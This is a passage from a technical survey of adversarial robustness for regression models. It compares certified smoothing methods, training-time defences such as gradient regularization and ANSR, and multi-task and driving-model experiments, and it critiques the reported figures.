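The certificate applies to a single noisy run. Up to 20% of such runs may still give unacceptable outputs, and the certificate doesn't limit how wrong those outputs are. The guarantee is also uncertain because $p_A$ is an estimate. Rekavandi and colleagues estimated it with 75% confidence in their main experiment, compared with 99.9% for Cohen and colleagues.

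In one simulation, which used a function of two variables with outputs between 0 and 35, averaging many noisy runs improved the certificate only slightly. "Discounting", which means accepting a wider range for the average than for single runs, produced larger radii. For a range centred on the prediction, the discounts widened the tolerance from 6 to 15 and 18. A tolerance 2.5 or 3 times as large would be expected to give a larger radius, so the result doesn't show that averaging made the model more stable.

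They also tested a model that estimates a camera's position from a photograph. Averaging reduced its error but gave smaller radii than a single noisy run, mainly because the possible positions covered a wide range.

#### Trimming the extremes

Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, remove the need for bounded outputs. They sort the noisy outputs, discard a fraction $\alpha$ at each end and average the rest. The result is the ordinary average when $\alpha = 0$ and approaches the median as $\alpha$ approaches one half.

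Suppose each noisy output is acceptable with probability 0.9, and the model uses 50 of them. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it discards the ten highest and the ten lowest, then averages the rest. If at most ten outputs are unacceptable, trimming removes them all, even if they are all too high. The average is therefore acceptable with probability at least 0.99, or at least 0.94 with $\alpha = 0.15$. Without trimming, the guarantee would require all 50 outputs to be acceptable, which has a probability of only 0.005.

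Trimming also enlarges the certified radius. With many samples, the trimmed average is almost certain to be acceptable if the share of acceptable outputs is even slightly above $1 - \alpha$. The radius is therefore close to $\sigma(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha))$. For $p_A = 0.95$, it is about $1.26\sigma$ with $\alpha = 0.35$ and $1.62\sigma$ with $\alpha = 0.49$, compared with $0.80\sigma$ for a single run at $P = 0.8$.

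Rekavandi and colleagues tested the method on camera positions in three outdoor scenes, with tolerances of 1 or 5 metres. Trimming gave a lower certified median error than the original model at every perturbation size they tried. This measure adds a 150 cm penalty whenever the perturbation exceeds an image's certified radius, so it depends on both accuracy and the size of the radius. Some images, such as those with poor lighting or obstructed views, had no useful certificate.

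The certificate also extends to other norms, but its radius for an $L_\infty$ attack is the $L_2$ radius divided by the square root of the number of input components. A colour image of 480 by 854 pixels has about 1.2 million components, so an $L_2$ radius of 0.1 guarantees protection only against changes of up to 0.00009 per component.

#### The centre of the range

Both papers formally define the acceptable range as centred on the true value, which nobody knows when the model is in use. The paper on trimming then centres the range on the original model's prediction $f(x)$, but the user receives the smoothed prediction $g(x)$. Zhang and Frank object that the certificate therefore doesn't directly describe the stability of the deployed model.

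Suppose the original model predicts 10, the smoothed model predicts 12, and the tolerance is 3. The certificate guarantees that the smoothed prediction stays between 7 and 13 under attack. An attack could therefore raise the smoothed prediction by at most 1 but lower it by up to 5, which is more than the tolerance. In general, two predictions in the acceptable range can differ by up to twice the tolerance.

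Zhang and Frank note that moving the range to $g(x)$ invalidates the proof, because the model estimates $g(x)$ from random samples and the range would then have a random centre. Median smoothing doesn't have this problem, because its certificate limits how far the median can move.

### A certificate from the variance

Zhang and Frank's certificate also applies to the deployed prediction. It guarantees that $|g(x+\delta) - g(x)|$ stays within a tolerance $t$, where $g$ is the ordinary average. The simplest version requires the variance of the outputs under noise, $C$, instead of a range for the outputs. We can derive the radius in four steps.

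1. Let $w(v)$ be the density of the noisy copies around $x + \delta$ at a point $v$, divided by the density of those around $x$. Averaging $f$ over the altered input's copies is the same as averaging $f \times w$ over the original's copies.
2. Since $w$ averages to 1, the change in the prediction is the average of $(f - g(x))(w - 1)$ over the original's copies.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this average is at most $\sqrt{C}\times\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(w)}$.
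4. For Gaussian noise, $\mathrm{Var}(w) = e^{\|\delta\|_2^2/\sigma^2} - 1$.

The prediction can therefore move by at most $\sqrt{C\,(e^{\|\delta\|_2^2/\sigma^2} - 1)}$. Setting this equal to $t$ and solving for the size of the perturbation gives

$$R = \sigma\sqrt{\log\Big(1 + \frac{t^2}{C}\Big)}$$

If the tolerance equals the standard deviation of the noisy outputs, then $t^2 = C$ and $R = \sigma\sqrt{\log 2} \approx 0.83\sigma$. If the tolerance is half the standard deviation, then $t^2 = C/4$ and $R \approx 0.47\sigma$. For example, if a steering model's outputs have a standard deviation of 2 degrees when $\sigma = 0.5$, the certified radius is 0.42 for a tolerance of 2 degrees and 0.24 for a tolerance of 1 degree.

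Zhang and Frank get the same formula by finding the worst model with variance $C$. Its outputs follow $w - 1$, so they grow exponentially in the direction of the attack. This model reaches the limit exactly, so the formula can't be tightened using the variance alone.

Rare extreme outputs are still a problem because they raise the variance. In the example where one output in a hundred is 1,000, the standard deviation is 98.5, and the certified radius for a tolerance of 1 is only $0.01\sigma$. Median smoothing certified $2.33\sigma$ for the same outputs.

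#### The gain from the gradient

The variance doesn't distinguish between steady change in one direction and irregular variation that averages out. Zhang and Frank therefore add the size of the smoothed model's gradient, $G$, which is its rate of change in the steepest direction. The largest possible movement under a perturbation of size $R$ is then

$$R\,G + \sqrt{C - \sigma^2G^2}\;\sqrt{e^{R^2/\sigma^2} - 1 - R^2/\sigma^2}$$

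The first term is how far a straight line with the same gradient would move. The second accounts for the variance that a straight line doesn't explain, and it grows slowly while $R$ is small. For a linear model, $C = \sigma^2G^2$, so the second term is zero and the certificate is exact. The table compares the certified radii for the two earlier tolerances.

| What is known | $t^2 = C$ | $t^2 = C/4$ |
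|---|---|---|
| Variance only | $0.83\sigma$ | $0.47\sigma$ |
| Variance and gradient, linear model | $1.00\sigma$ | $0.50\sigma$ |
| Variance and gradient, gradient of zero | $1.07\sigma$ | $0.80\sigma$ |

The improvement is largest when the tolerance is small and the smoothed model is nearly flat, even if the original model's outputs vary a lot. Zhang and Frank also prove that the worst attack follows the gradient. The certificate therefore needs only the gradient's size, which takes far fewer samples to estimate than its full direction.

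#### Rotated digits and ages

Zhang and Frank tested a version that also uses the average output and its known range. The task was to predict the rotation angle of handwritten digits in 100 MNIST test images, with a tolerance of 10 degrees. The table shows each method at the noise level that gave it the highest mean radius. The last three columns give the share of images whose clean prediction was within 10 degrees of the true angle and whose certified radius was at least the stated size.

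| Method | Noise $\sigma$ | Mean radius | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.15 | Radius 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without gradient | 0.06 | 0.090 | 81% | 2% | 1% |
| With gradient | 0.75 | 0.210 | 95% | 95% | 54% |
| α-smoothing | 0.06 | 0.120 | 80% | 39% | 7% |

An $L_2$ radius of 0.21 lets an attacker change one pixel by 21% of its range, or all 784 pixels by 0.75% each. The gradient version certified all 100 images, while α-smoothing failed on six. At noise levels of 0.5 and above, α-smoothing certified none, because too few noisy outputs fell within the acceptable range.

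The results are only partly comparable. All methods used a "success probability" of 0.9, but for α-smoothing this is the probability of an acceptable output, while for Zhang and Frank's method it is the statistical confidence in the certificate. Zhang and Frank's confidence limits also rely on a large-sample approximation, whereas Cohen and colleagues' are exact for any number of samples.

To check the certificates, Zhang and Frank used PGD to attack the smoothed model with $\sigma = 0.5$. On two of the 100 images, a perturbation smaller than the certified radius moved the prediction beyond the tolerance. In one case, the perturbation was only 39% of the radius. They attribute these failures to estimation error and note that 2% is within the 5% failure rate they expected. No attack in the search succeeded on 18 of the images. On the other 82, a successful attack needed a perturbation 3.4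 times the certified radius on average, so most of the certificates were conservative.

Zhang and Frank also tested a model that estimates people's ages from photographs, with a tolerance of 6 years. The mean certified radius was 2.15 with the gradient, 1.65 without it and 0.82 for α-smoothing, which failed on 59 of 100 images.

### Stable predictions that are wrong

For age prediction, all the methods had their highest mean radius at $\sigma = 0.75$, a standard deviation of three quarters of the full pixel range. Strong noise can make a prediction stable by removing real differences between inputs. For example, *RS-Reg*'s test function includes the term $10\sin(2x_1)$. Averaging this term over noise with the paper's $\sigma = 0.23$ lowers its peaks from 10 to 9.0, and $\sigma = 0.75$ would lower them to 3.2. The smoothed function is flat at its peaks, which favours a large certified radius,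 but at $\sigma = 0.75$ the prediction there would be wrong by 6.8.

A certified label can also be wrong, so Cohen and colleagues count an image towards certified accuracy only if its label is both correct and certified. That label stays correct under every permitted attack. Zhang and Frank use a similar measure in the digit experiment, but it gives a weaker guarantee. If the clean prediction is wrong by up to 10 degrees and an attack can move it by another 10, the error under attack can reach 20 degrees. Guaranteeing a total error of at most 10 degrees for a prediction already wrong by 4 would require a certificate with a tolerance of 6.

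The certified digit predictions were mostly accurate. At radius 0.15, the images certified by the gradient version had a mean clean error of 3.9 degrees. If the certificates hold, an attack can add at most the 10-degree tolerance to each error, so the average error for these images under attack can't exceed 13.9 degrees.

### Cutting the output range into classes

One could divide the output range into bins and use Cohen and colleagues' method unchanged. Suppose a steering model has bins 10 degrees wide, and its outputs under noise are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The table shows the radius that $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ gives for three predictions in the bin from 10 to 20 degrees.

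| Prediction | Noisy outputs in the bin | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 98.8% | $2.24\sigma$ |
| 19° | 69.1% | $0.50\sigma$ |
| 19.9° | 52.0% | $0.05\sigma$ |

The model is equally sensitive in all three cases, but the certified radius shrinks almost to zero near the edge of the bin. An attack that moves the prediction from 19.9 to 20.1 degrees succeeds because it changes the bin, while one that moves it from 10.1 to 19.9 doesn't. The certificate also doesn't limit how far the prediction can move once it leaves the bin, so the new prediction could be 21 degrees or 170. Wider bins put fewer predictions near an edge but allow more movement inside each bin.

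Centring the bin on the prediction removes the edge problem. Rekavandi and colleagues show that their single-run certificate with $P = 50\%$ is the same as the certificate of a classifier with two labels, inside and outside the acceptable range. With a range of 5 degrees on either side, every prediction in the table would have a radius of $2.24\sigma$. But the certificate would still not limit how far the output could move once it left the range.

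Median smoothing limits how far the prediction can move, because its proof holds for a threshold at any level. For the same noisy outputs, the median can move by at most 2 degrees under a perturbation of size $\sigma$, 4 degrees under $2\sigma$ and 6 degrees under $3\sigma$. Chiang and colleagues' method smooths each continuous coordinate directly, although Zhang and Frank describe it as discretising the output.

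### Smoothing trajectory predictions

Smoothing may also reduce errors in practice without a certificate. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, tested it on models that predict where another vehicle will drive. The attacker drives that vehicle and makes small, physically possible changes to its path so that an autonomous car mispredicts the vehicle's next movements.

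They used two models, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, and two datasets. L-GAP contains left turns in a driving simulator, and rounD contains recordings from German roundabouts. The smoothed model averaged 20 predictions made from noisy inputs. They added the noise either to the vehicle's recorded positions or to its controls, such as acceleration, from which they recalculated the path. The table gives the average distance in metres between predicted and actual positions, before and after smoothing with $\sigma = 0.25$ m. For each model, it shows results for the type of noise that reduced the error in every attack.

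| Dataset and model | Noise in | No attack | Attack up to 0.25 m | Attack up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-GAP, Trajectron++ | positions | 0.473 → 0.471 | 0.663 → 0.637 | 2.057 → 2.020 |
| L-GAP, ADAPT | controls | 1.169 → 1.164 | 1.867 → 1.509 | 2.952 → 1.428 |
| rounD, Trajectron++ | positions | 0.116 → 0.341 | 4.989 → 1.405 | 6.335 → 2.708 |
| rounD, ADAPT | controls | 0.537 → 0.494 | 0.655 → 0.541 | 0.747 → 0.569 |

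Under the strongest attack, smoothing reduced the error by 2% to 57%. Schumann and colleagues conclude that smoothing reduces clean accuracy at most marginally. This is true in three of the four cases, but for Trajectron++ on rounD, the clean error almost tripled.

The wrong kind of noise increased error considerably. Adding noise with $\sigma = 1$ m to the controls raised Trajectron++'s error on rounD under the weakest attack from 4.989 to 10.604 m. Adding the same amount to the positions raised ADAPT's clean error on L-GAP from 1.169 to 6.576 m. A noise setting that suits one model therefore may not suit another, even on the same task.

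These results are empirical, and Schumann and colleagues leave certificates for future work. They also don't describe an attack that averages its gradients over the smoothing noise, so an adaptive attacker might cause larger errors.

On rounD, they also trained the models with the noise used for prediction. With $\sigma = 0.25$ m in the controls, this reduced the smoothed Trajectron++'s error under the strongest attack from 4.880 to 1.104 m but raised ADAPT's from 0.569 to 0.685 m.

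## Training-time defences tested on numerical targets

A training-time defence changes the model, so unlike smoothing it doesn't need many noisy copies of the input at each prediction. The main examples for classifiers are adversarial training and penalties on sensitivity. Both can also reduce a regressor's error under attack, but by amounts that vary widely between targets.

### Two borrowed defences and one made for regression

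Nguyen and Raff compared three defences in 2018. One was gradient regularization, in a version of the penalty on sensitivity that suits $L_\infty$ attacks. A small attack of size $\varepsilon$ can raise the loss by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute input gradients, so training minimises

$$L(x) + \sigma\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

where $\sigma$ is normally set to the attack size.

With squared error, this penalty is zero wherever the model fits its training target exactly, however sensitive the prediction is there. A gradient attack fails at the same points.

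Another defence came from robust statistics. It replaces the squared error of a residual $r$ with the pseudo-Huber loss,

$$\delta^2\Big(\sqrt{1 + (r/\delta)^2} - 1\Big)$$

This loss is about half the squared error for residuals much smaller than $\delta$, but grows only in proportion to the residual for much larger ones. With $\delta = 1$, a residual of 10 gives a loss of about 9, while half the squared error would be 50. A few extreme targets therefore have less influence on the fit. Nguyen and Raff reasoned that a model that doesn't fit outliers closely learns a simpler function, which gives an attacker less to exploit.

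The remaining defence, adversarial numerical stability regularization (ANSR), is a penalty made for regression. Its designers argued that penalties from classification discourage every change in output, but a regressor's output has to change when its input does. For each training example, ANSR exempts changes that look reasonable given the data.

1. Find the nearest other training example and note how much the two targets differ.
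2. Draw 100 random points around the example, within a radius proportional to the distance to that neighbour.
3. Calculate how far the prediction moves at each point.
4. Count any movement no larger than the difference between the two targets as zero. Square the others, and add the average to the training loss, multiplied by a chosen strength.

Suppose a house sold for £400,000 and the most similar house sold for £410,000. A small random change to the first house's features incurs no penalty if it moves the predicted price by £8,000, but if it moves the predicted price by £15,000, the whole £15,000 counts towards the penalty.

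This exemption depends on the two targets being accurate. If the similar house sold for exactly £400,000, ANSR would exempt nothing. If its owner had sold it cheaply to a relative for £300,000, ANSR would exempt swings of up to £100,000. The method also uses random points instead of the worst ones, and Nguyen and Raff acknowledge that random points may miss the regions where adversarial examples lie.

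### Six targets under attack

Nguyen and Raff tested the defences on six numerical targets from five public datasets. The smallest dataset had 506 areas of Boston, described by 13 features, and the largest had 107,856 malware samples, described by 482 features. Every network had one hidden layer, as wide as its input. The attacker could change each normalised feature by up to 0.1, using FGSM or ten steps of PGD. Nguyen and Raff trained each network six times from different random starting weights and chose each defence's settings to minimise error under PGD.

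The table shows the average squared error, first on clean inputs and then under PGD. The last column gives the results for all three defences combined. For the two naval targets, which describe wear in a simulated ship's engine, the figures are in thousandths.

| Target | No defence | Gradient regularization | Pseudo-Huber | ANSR | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 14.7 → 48.9 | 13.2 → 37.3 | 14.4 → 43.6 | 14.8 → 25.0 | 16.3 → 25.2 |
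| Murders per community (Crime) | 1,840 → 2,010 | 1,760 → 1,910 | 295 → 354 | 252 → 287 | 315 → 348 |
| Position of a CT slice | 94 → 522 | 102 → 376 | 96 → 545 | 145 → 321 | 130 → 270 |
| Malware risk score | 0.067 → 0.322 | 0.072 → 0.157 | 0.066 → 0.287 | 0.062 → 0.251 | 0.181 → 0.194 |
| Naval compressor wear | 0.34 → 17.3 | 0.36 → 14.2 | 0.35 → 14.4 | 0.31 → 11.8 | 0.32 → 12.2 |
| Naval turbine wear | 0.14 → 13.2 | 0.15 → 13.3 | 0.13 → 15.4 | 0.16 → 12.7 | 0.20 → 11.9 |

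Gradient regularization reduced the error under attack on five of the six targets, so this defence carried over from classification to some extent. ANSR did better than gradient regularization on five of the six. Some differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On Crime, for example, gradient regularization lowered the error under attack by 100, but the standard deviation across runs was about 180.

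The Boston result is the clearest gain in robustness. The root-mean-square error on clean inputs was about $3,800 with or without ANSR. Under attack, it rose to about $7,000 without a defence and $5,000 with ANSR, so ANSR halved the squared error.

On Crime, ANSR reduced the error under attack from 2,010 to 287, mostly because it fit the clean data better. The error on clean data fell from 1,840 to 252, while the increase caused by the attack fell from about 170 to 35. The pseudo-Huber loss, which does not directly limit sensitivity, achieved much of the same improvement. The target ranges up to 1,000 murders, and Nguyen and Raff attribute the undefended network's poor fit to outliers.

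Even the fall from 170 to 35 overstates the gain in stability, because an attack adds more squared error where the residual is already large. Under attack, the typical error rose by 1.9 murders without a defence, from 42.9 to 44.8, and by about 1.1 with ANSR, from 15.9 to 16.9. If the attack had still added 1.9 to ANSR's smaller clean error, the squared error would have risen by about 65. By this rough calculation, the smaller clean error accounts for most of the fall.

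On the CT data, ANSR reduced the error under attack by 39% but raised the error on clean data by 54%. It helped only a little on the naval data, where the attack still multiplied the squared error for compressor wear by 38 and for turbine wear by 78.

#### The malware exception

Gradient regularization performed best on the malware data, where the target is a risk score between 0 and 1. Under PGD, its squared error was 0.157, while the undefended network, the pseudo-Huber loss and ANSR all had errors above 0.25. A model that always returns 0.5 would have done better than those three. It is never off by more than 0.5, so its squared error is at most 0.25, and no attack can change its output.

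It did so well because Nguyen and Raff allowed much stronger penalties than usual. The best $\sigma$ was 2.9, 29 times the attack size of 0.1. Using the standard rule from classification would have missed this setting.

The figure of 0.157 is also too low. One-step FGSM caused an error of 0.169 in the same networks, so ten-step PGD must have missed some harmful changes. The networks for this dataset ended in a sigmoid, which keeps the output between 0 and 1 and flattens near both ends. Where the sigmoid is flat, the gradient is close to zero and gives an attack little information about how to change the input, as also happens with confident classifiers.

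With all three defences combined, PGD raised the error of the malware predictions only from 0.181 on clean inputs to 0.194. But the clean error was 2.7 times that of the undefended network, so this stability came mainly from the model being less accurate.

#### Large errors and average errors

An average can hide whether a defence prevents the largest errors or only makes them rarer, so Nguyen and Raff also plotted the distribution of errors under attack. ANSR reduced the largest errors and, on every dataset except malware, moved most of the others close to zero. The other two defences changed the shape of the distribution much less.

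These attacks followed the gradient of the squared error from the original input, so they may have pushed some predictions in the less harmful direction. The true adversarial errors could therefore be larger than the table shows for every method.

*Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also aims for stability, replacing squared error with a loss that encourages similar predictions for similar inputs. It reports better adversarial robustness on six regression tasks than five other information-bottleneck methods. Such methods train a network to keep only the information about its input that it needs for the prediction. The comparison doesn't show how the loss would perform against adversarial training.

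### One family of defences on labels and numbers

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* provides the strongest empirical case for transfer because it tests the same defences on both classification and regression. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua trained Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of fixed values. One network classified MNIST digits, and others predicted wine quality from 11 chemical measurements, the heating needs of buildings from 8 design features, and house prices in California.

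Standard adversarial training in these experiments used equal numbers of clean inputs and inputs altered by one gradient step. A "mixed adversary" chose at random between noise and several kinds of one-step attack. A "learned adversary" was a second network that generated perturbations and was trained alternately with the first.

They also tested two forms of purification, which act at prediction time. Both forms take 100 random training inputs and estimate how likely an attacker would be to turn each one into the input received. Both then average the model's predictions for these inputs, giving more weight to the more likely inputs. The online form also gives more weight to the versions of the network that best explain the input received, while the offline form weights all versions equally.

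The table shows results on clean inputs and then under 50-step PGD with an $L_2$ limit of 2. MNIST results are accuracies (higher is better), and the others are root-mean-square errors (lower is better). The figure in brackets is the largest average error from any of four attacks. On MNIST, PGD was always the strongest attack.

| Defence | MNIST accuracy | Wine error | Energy error | California error |
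|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 → 0.06 | 0.75 → 15.19 (22.47) | 2.32 → 8.55 (9.73) | 0.20 → 0.43 (0.76) |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.87 → 0.14 | 0.76 → 6.46 (8.60) | 2.41 → 6.26 (8.59) | 0.31 → 1.69 (3.82) |
| Mixed adversary | 0.97 → 0.70 | 0.74 → 1.09 (1.53) | 2.27 → 2.93 (4.69) | 0.23 → 0.52 (0.63) |
| Learned adversary | 0.96 → 0.60 | 0.79 → 0.90 (0.96) | 2.25 → 3.71 (5.91) | 0.33 → 0.41 (0.46) |
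| Online purification | 0.89 → 0.81 | 1.11 → 1.11 (1.11) | 2.96 → 3.19 (3.19) | 0.44 → 0.44 (0.45) |
| Offline purification | 0.87 → 0.77 | 1.13 → 1.15 (1.15) | 2.85 → 2.98 (3.18) | 0.43 → 0.45 (0.45) |

Arce and colleagues conclude that their main findings, that mixing clean and attacked examples is valuable and that purification has limits, "hold consistently across learning paradigms". The table supports much of this. On all four tasks, the mixed adversary kept clean performance close to the undefended network's, while purification made it worse.

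The ranking under PGD is less consistent. Online purification did best on MNIST, the learned adversary on Wine, and the mixed adversary on Energy. On California housing, the undefended network had a lower error than every defence except the learned adversary. The rankings differ among the three regression tasks as well as between those tasks and MNIST, so these differences can't be due only to predicting numbers instead of labels.

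Part of the disagreement comes from relying on PGD. On Wine, a single gradient step raised the undefended network's error to 15.32, slightly more than the 15.19 from 50 steps of PGD. PGD+, which aims half its steps at increasing the model's uncertainty, raised the error to 22.47. If PGD and PGD+ stayed within the same perturbation limit, PGD missed a large part of the possible damage.

If we rank the defences by how well each withstands the strongest attack on it, the order on Energy is almost the same as on MNIST. The two forms of purification come first, followed by the mixed adversary, the learned adversary, standard adversarial training and no defence. On California housing, purification and the learned adversary perform about equally, and both beat the undefended network. Wine is still an exception, with the learned adversary ahead. Overall, these results support transfer more strongly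 than the PGD results alone do.

The purification results overstate robustness if the attacks ignored the purification step. DiffPure's robustness score, for example, fell sharply when researchers tested it with adaptive attacks, which account for that step.

#### Errors larger than a constant's

Standard adversarial training was not a practical success on Wine, despite a seemingly large reduction in error under PGD from 15.19 to 6.46. On MNIST, it raised accuracy only from 6% to 14%.

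*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), by the same researchers, describes the wine scores as running from 3 to 8. On that scale, a model that always predicts 5.5 is never wrong by more than 2.5. Limiting the undefended network's predictions to between 3 and 8 would keep every error at or below 5. Either of these trivial methods would give a smaller error than standard adversarial training did.

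The error of the best constant prediction equals the standard deviation of the scores. If Arce and colleagues rescaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1 before training, purification's error of 1.11 would be slightly worse than the error of about 1 from ignoring the measurements and predicting a constant. If they used the raw scores, the comparison depends on how widely the scores vary. In the earlier paper, a linear regression on the raw scores had an error of 0.90 on clean inputs. If both papers used the same scale, purification was less accurate than this simple model even without an attack.

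A similar baseline for an MNIST classifier is to always predict the same digit, which would be right about 10% of the time. Online purification was right 81% of the time under PGD.

#### Why purification may cost a regressor more

Purification reduced clean accuracy on MNIST from 96% to 89%, raised clean error on Wine by 48%, and more than doubled clean error on California housing. The regression errors may have risen because purification bases its prediction on training examples that resemble the input. If the input is a handwritten 7 and the most likely original is a different handwritten 7, the label is still right. But two wines with similar measurements can have different scores, and two similar houses usually have different prices, so replacing one example with another gives a regressor an error equal to the difference between their true values.

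Arce and colleagues attribute the loss to oversmoothing of the predictions. Their probability estimates on MNIST show that looking only at the predicted labels misses part of the problem there too. The average negative log-probability of the correct digit, for which lower is better, was 0.12 for the undefended network on clean images and 3.46 for online purification. Purification usually chose the right digit, but its probabilities scored worse than giving every digit a probability of one tenth, which would score 2.30.

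#### Differences in data, networks and attacks

The classifier and the regressors also differed in ways unrelated to their outputs. The MNIST network had two convolutional layers, which suit images, while the regression networks had two ordinary layers of 16 units each.

The attack limit was an $L_2$ change of 2 for every task. Spread evenly, a change of that size alters each of a digit's 784 pixels by about 0.07, but each of 11 wine measurements by 0.6. If the wine measurements were scaled to a standard deviation of 1, such a change could describe a noticeably different wine, and part of the error would be unavoidable. In their earlier paper, Arce and colleagues attacked a linear regression on the wine data with much smaller limits. The error rose from 0.90 to 2.04 with a limit of 0.2 and to 4.75 with 0.5.

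Standard adversarial training was also a weak version of the method because it used one-step attacks, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD. In a further MNIST experiment, Arce and colleagues added random noise to the one-step attacks during training, and accuracy rose from 14% to 67% under PGD and from 87% to 96% on clean inputs. The poor results of standard adversarial training are therefore weak evidence of how well PGD training would transfer to regression.

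The wine data could support a closer comparison, using the same wines, network and attack to test both classification and regression. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Wine Quality* entry describes the dataset as suitable for either task, because each score can serve as a label or a number.

### An adversary that is too strong in training

Training against a powerful adversary can leave a regressor no more robust than ordinary training does. Benfield and colleagues trained linear models on wine scores and house prices while a simulated adversary altered some training examples to obtain higher predictions. They then altered a tenth of the test examples in the same way and measured the average squared error over the whole test set.

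The error was lowest when the adversary controlled only one training example for wine and two for houses. As the adversary gained control of more examples, the error rose again and levelled off near that of ordinary linear regression. Benfield and colleagues explain that the model then overestimates the adversary's power.

Their formula for the test attacks uses an initial set of weights, not the final weights of the model under test. An attacker who adapted to the defended model might cause larger errors. The test set was also mostly clean, so the model with the lowest average error may not be the one that best withstands an attack.

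### Networks with both kinds of output

If separate models predict labels and numbers, differences between their results could come from the task or from the network. A multi-task network reduces this problem because its tasks share a set of layers, called the backbone, and each task has its own output part, called a head.

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) reported in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* that models trained on several tasks at once were more robust to attacks on individual tasks. Their theory predicts the largest benefit when the tasks' gradients are uncorrelated, because a single input change that harms every task is then harder to find.

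Ghamizi and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, tested this claim more widely. They trained 935 models on combinations of 11 tasks from a large collection of indoor images. For semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to, they used cross-entropy as the training loss. For the other tasks, such as estimating the distance to each point in the scene, they used the average absolute error.

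Measuring an attack's success rate on numerical outputs requires an arbitrary threshold, so the table shows the relative increase in error instead. A value of 5 means the attack added five times the clean error. The table covers four numerical tasks, each trained alone and together with segmentation. Auto-PGD is a stronger form of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Numerical task | PGD, alone | PGD, with segmentation | Auto-PGD, alone | Auto-PGD, with segmentation |
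|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 5.61 | 5.74 | 23.88 | 17.17 |
| Euclidean distance | 6.40 | 5.93 | 20.15 | 15.50 |
| Surface direction | 10.82 | 7.43 | 19.02 | 12.99 |
| Edges between objects | 22.57 | 12.93 | 81.77 | 135.4 |

Adding segmentation, the classification task, reduced the relative damage to three of the four numerical tasks under each attack, though the three differed between attacks. For edges, it appeared to give a gain of more than 40% under PGD but caused a loss of more than 60% under Auto-PGD. Adding a numerical task didn't protect segmentation, whose relative damage under PGD was 0.82 alone and between 0.86 and 0.97 with another task.

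The much lower values for segmentation don't show that predicting labels is more robust than predicting numbers. If segmentation error is one minus the overlap between the predicted and true regions, it can't exceed 1, so a clean error of 0.5 can at most double, which is a relative increase of 1. Depth error has no such limit. A relative measure also makes an accurate model look fragile, because the same added error is a larger multiple of a small clean error.

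Ghamizi and colleagues also changed the weight given to each task in training. With weights that an earlier study had chosen for clean performance, the value for depth trained with segmentation fell from 5.74 to 1.25 under PGD but rose from 17.17 to 18.27 under Auto-PGD. The new weights made the model harder for PGD to attack but not more robust. They conclude that the choice of tasks matters more than their number, since adding a vulnerable task can make the whole network more vulnerable.

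#### Protecting one output by training the other

None of these models used adversarial training. One can test whether a classification defence protects a numerical output by applying the defence to a model's classification head and attacking its regression head. Two studies from 2026 come close to this test.

*LipSSD* (2026) examines an object detector with a limited Lipschitz constant and a temperature setting that trades clean accuracy for robustness. The trade-off remained when the attack targeted the regression loss, which trains box positions, so the setting probably affects the shared backbone as well as the labels. But the score used, mAP@50, accepts any box that has the right label and overlaps the true box by at least half, so it doesn't measure how far an attack moves the boxes that still pass.

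*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* gives a more direct result, from a network that looks for a faint object in CT images of a plastic test block. One part of the network outputs a confidence score, which is then rounded to one of four classes, and another part outputs the object's coordinates. Balli and colleagues trained the network on a mixture of clean images and images altered by FGSM to change the confidence score. They did not attack the coordinates during training.

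The confidence score became much more robust. A Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that succeeds, worked 52% of the time before the training and 7% after it. FGSM attacks on the coordinates also succeeded less often, particularly with small perturbations. Balli and colleagues infer that the training made the shared features more robust. They found no significant loss of performance on clean images. When they added training against attacks on the coordinates, FGSM's success rate against them fell further.

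This is evidence that robustness can spread from one output to another, but both outputs are partly numerical and partly categorical. The confidence "classifier" is trained with squared error to predict a number between 0 and 1, which becomes a class only when it is rounded. For the coordinates, Balli and colleagues sorted the distance from the correct position into three classes and counted an attack as successful if it changed the class. Their results therefore show that fewer attacks changed the class, but not how many millimetres of error remained.

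## Classification defences tried on driving and image-quality models

Many defences for image classifiers transform the picture before the model sees it, which works only if the right answer stays the same. A rotated photograph of a cat still shows a cat. But rotating a road scene changes the correct steering angle, and removing noise from a photograph should raise its image-quality score.

A defence that applies the transformation $T$ relies on $f^*(T(x)) = f^*(x)$, where $f^*$ gives the true answer. Where this fails, even a perfect model makes an error of $|f^*(T(x)) - f^*(x)|$ on clean inputs. The defender can sometimes correct for the change. For example, mirroring a road scene reverses the sign of the steering angle, so the defender can mirror the image, run the model and reverse the sign of its answer. The defender can't make such a correction when a filter removes an unknown amount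 of damage from a photograph, because the change in the true quality score is also unknown.

Whether the condition holds depends on the task as well as the kind of output. Mirroring a photograph doesn't change its numerical quality score, but it swaps the labels "left turn" and "right turn". Still, most image labels describe what a picture shows, while numerical targets often describe position or quality, which transformations change more easily.

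Attacks can also change the correct answer. *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics* points out that an attacked image still shows the same thing, so its true label is known, but its perceived quality has changed. The defence then has to recover the original image's score from a slightly damaged copy.

### Steering as a label and as a number

Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019), in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, attacked the same kind of network both as a classifier and as a regressor. They used 33,608 road images from a Udacity competition, in which the steering angles are divided by 25. For classification, they labelled angles above 0.15 "right", those below −0.15 "left" and the rest "straight". Their Epoch and NVIDIA classifiers, named after their architectures, were 90% and 86% accurate. For regression, they removed the softmax layer and reported results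 only for Epoch.

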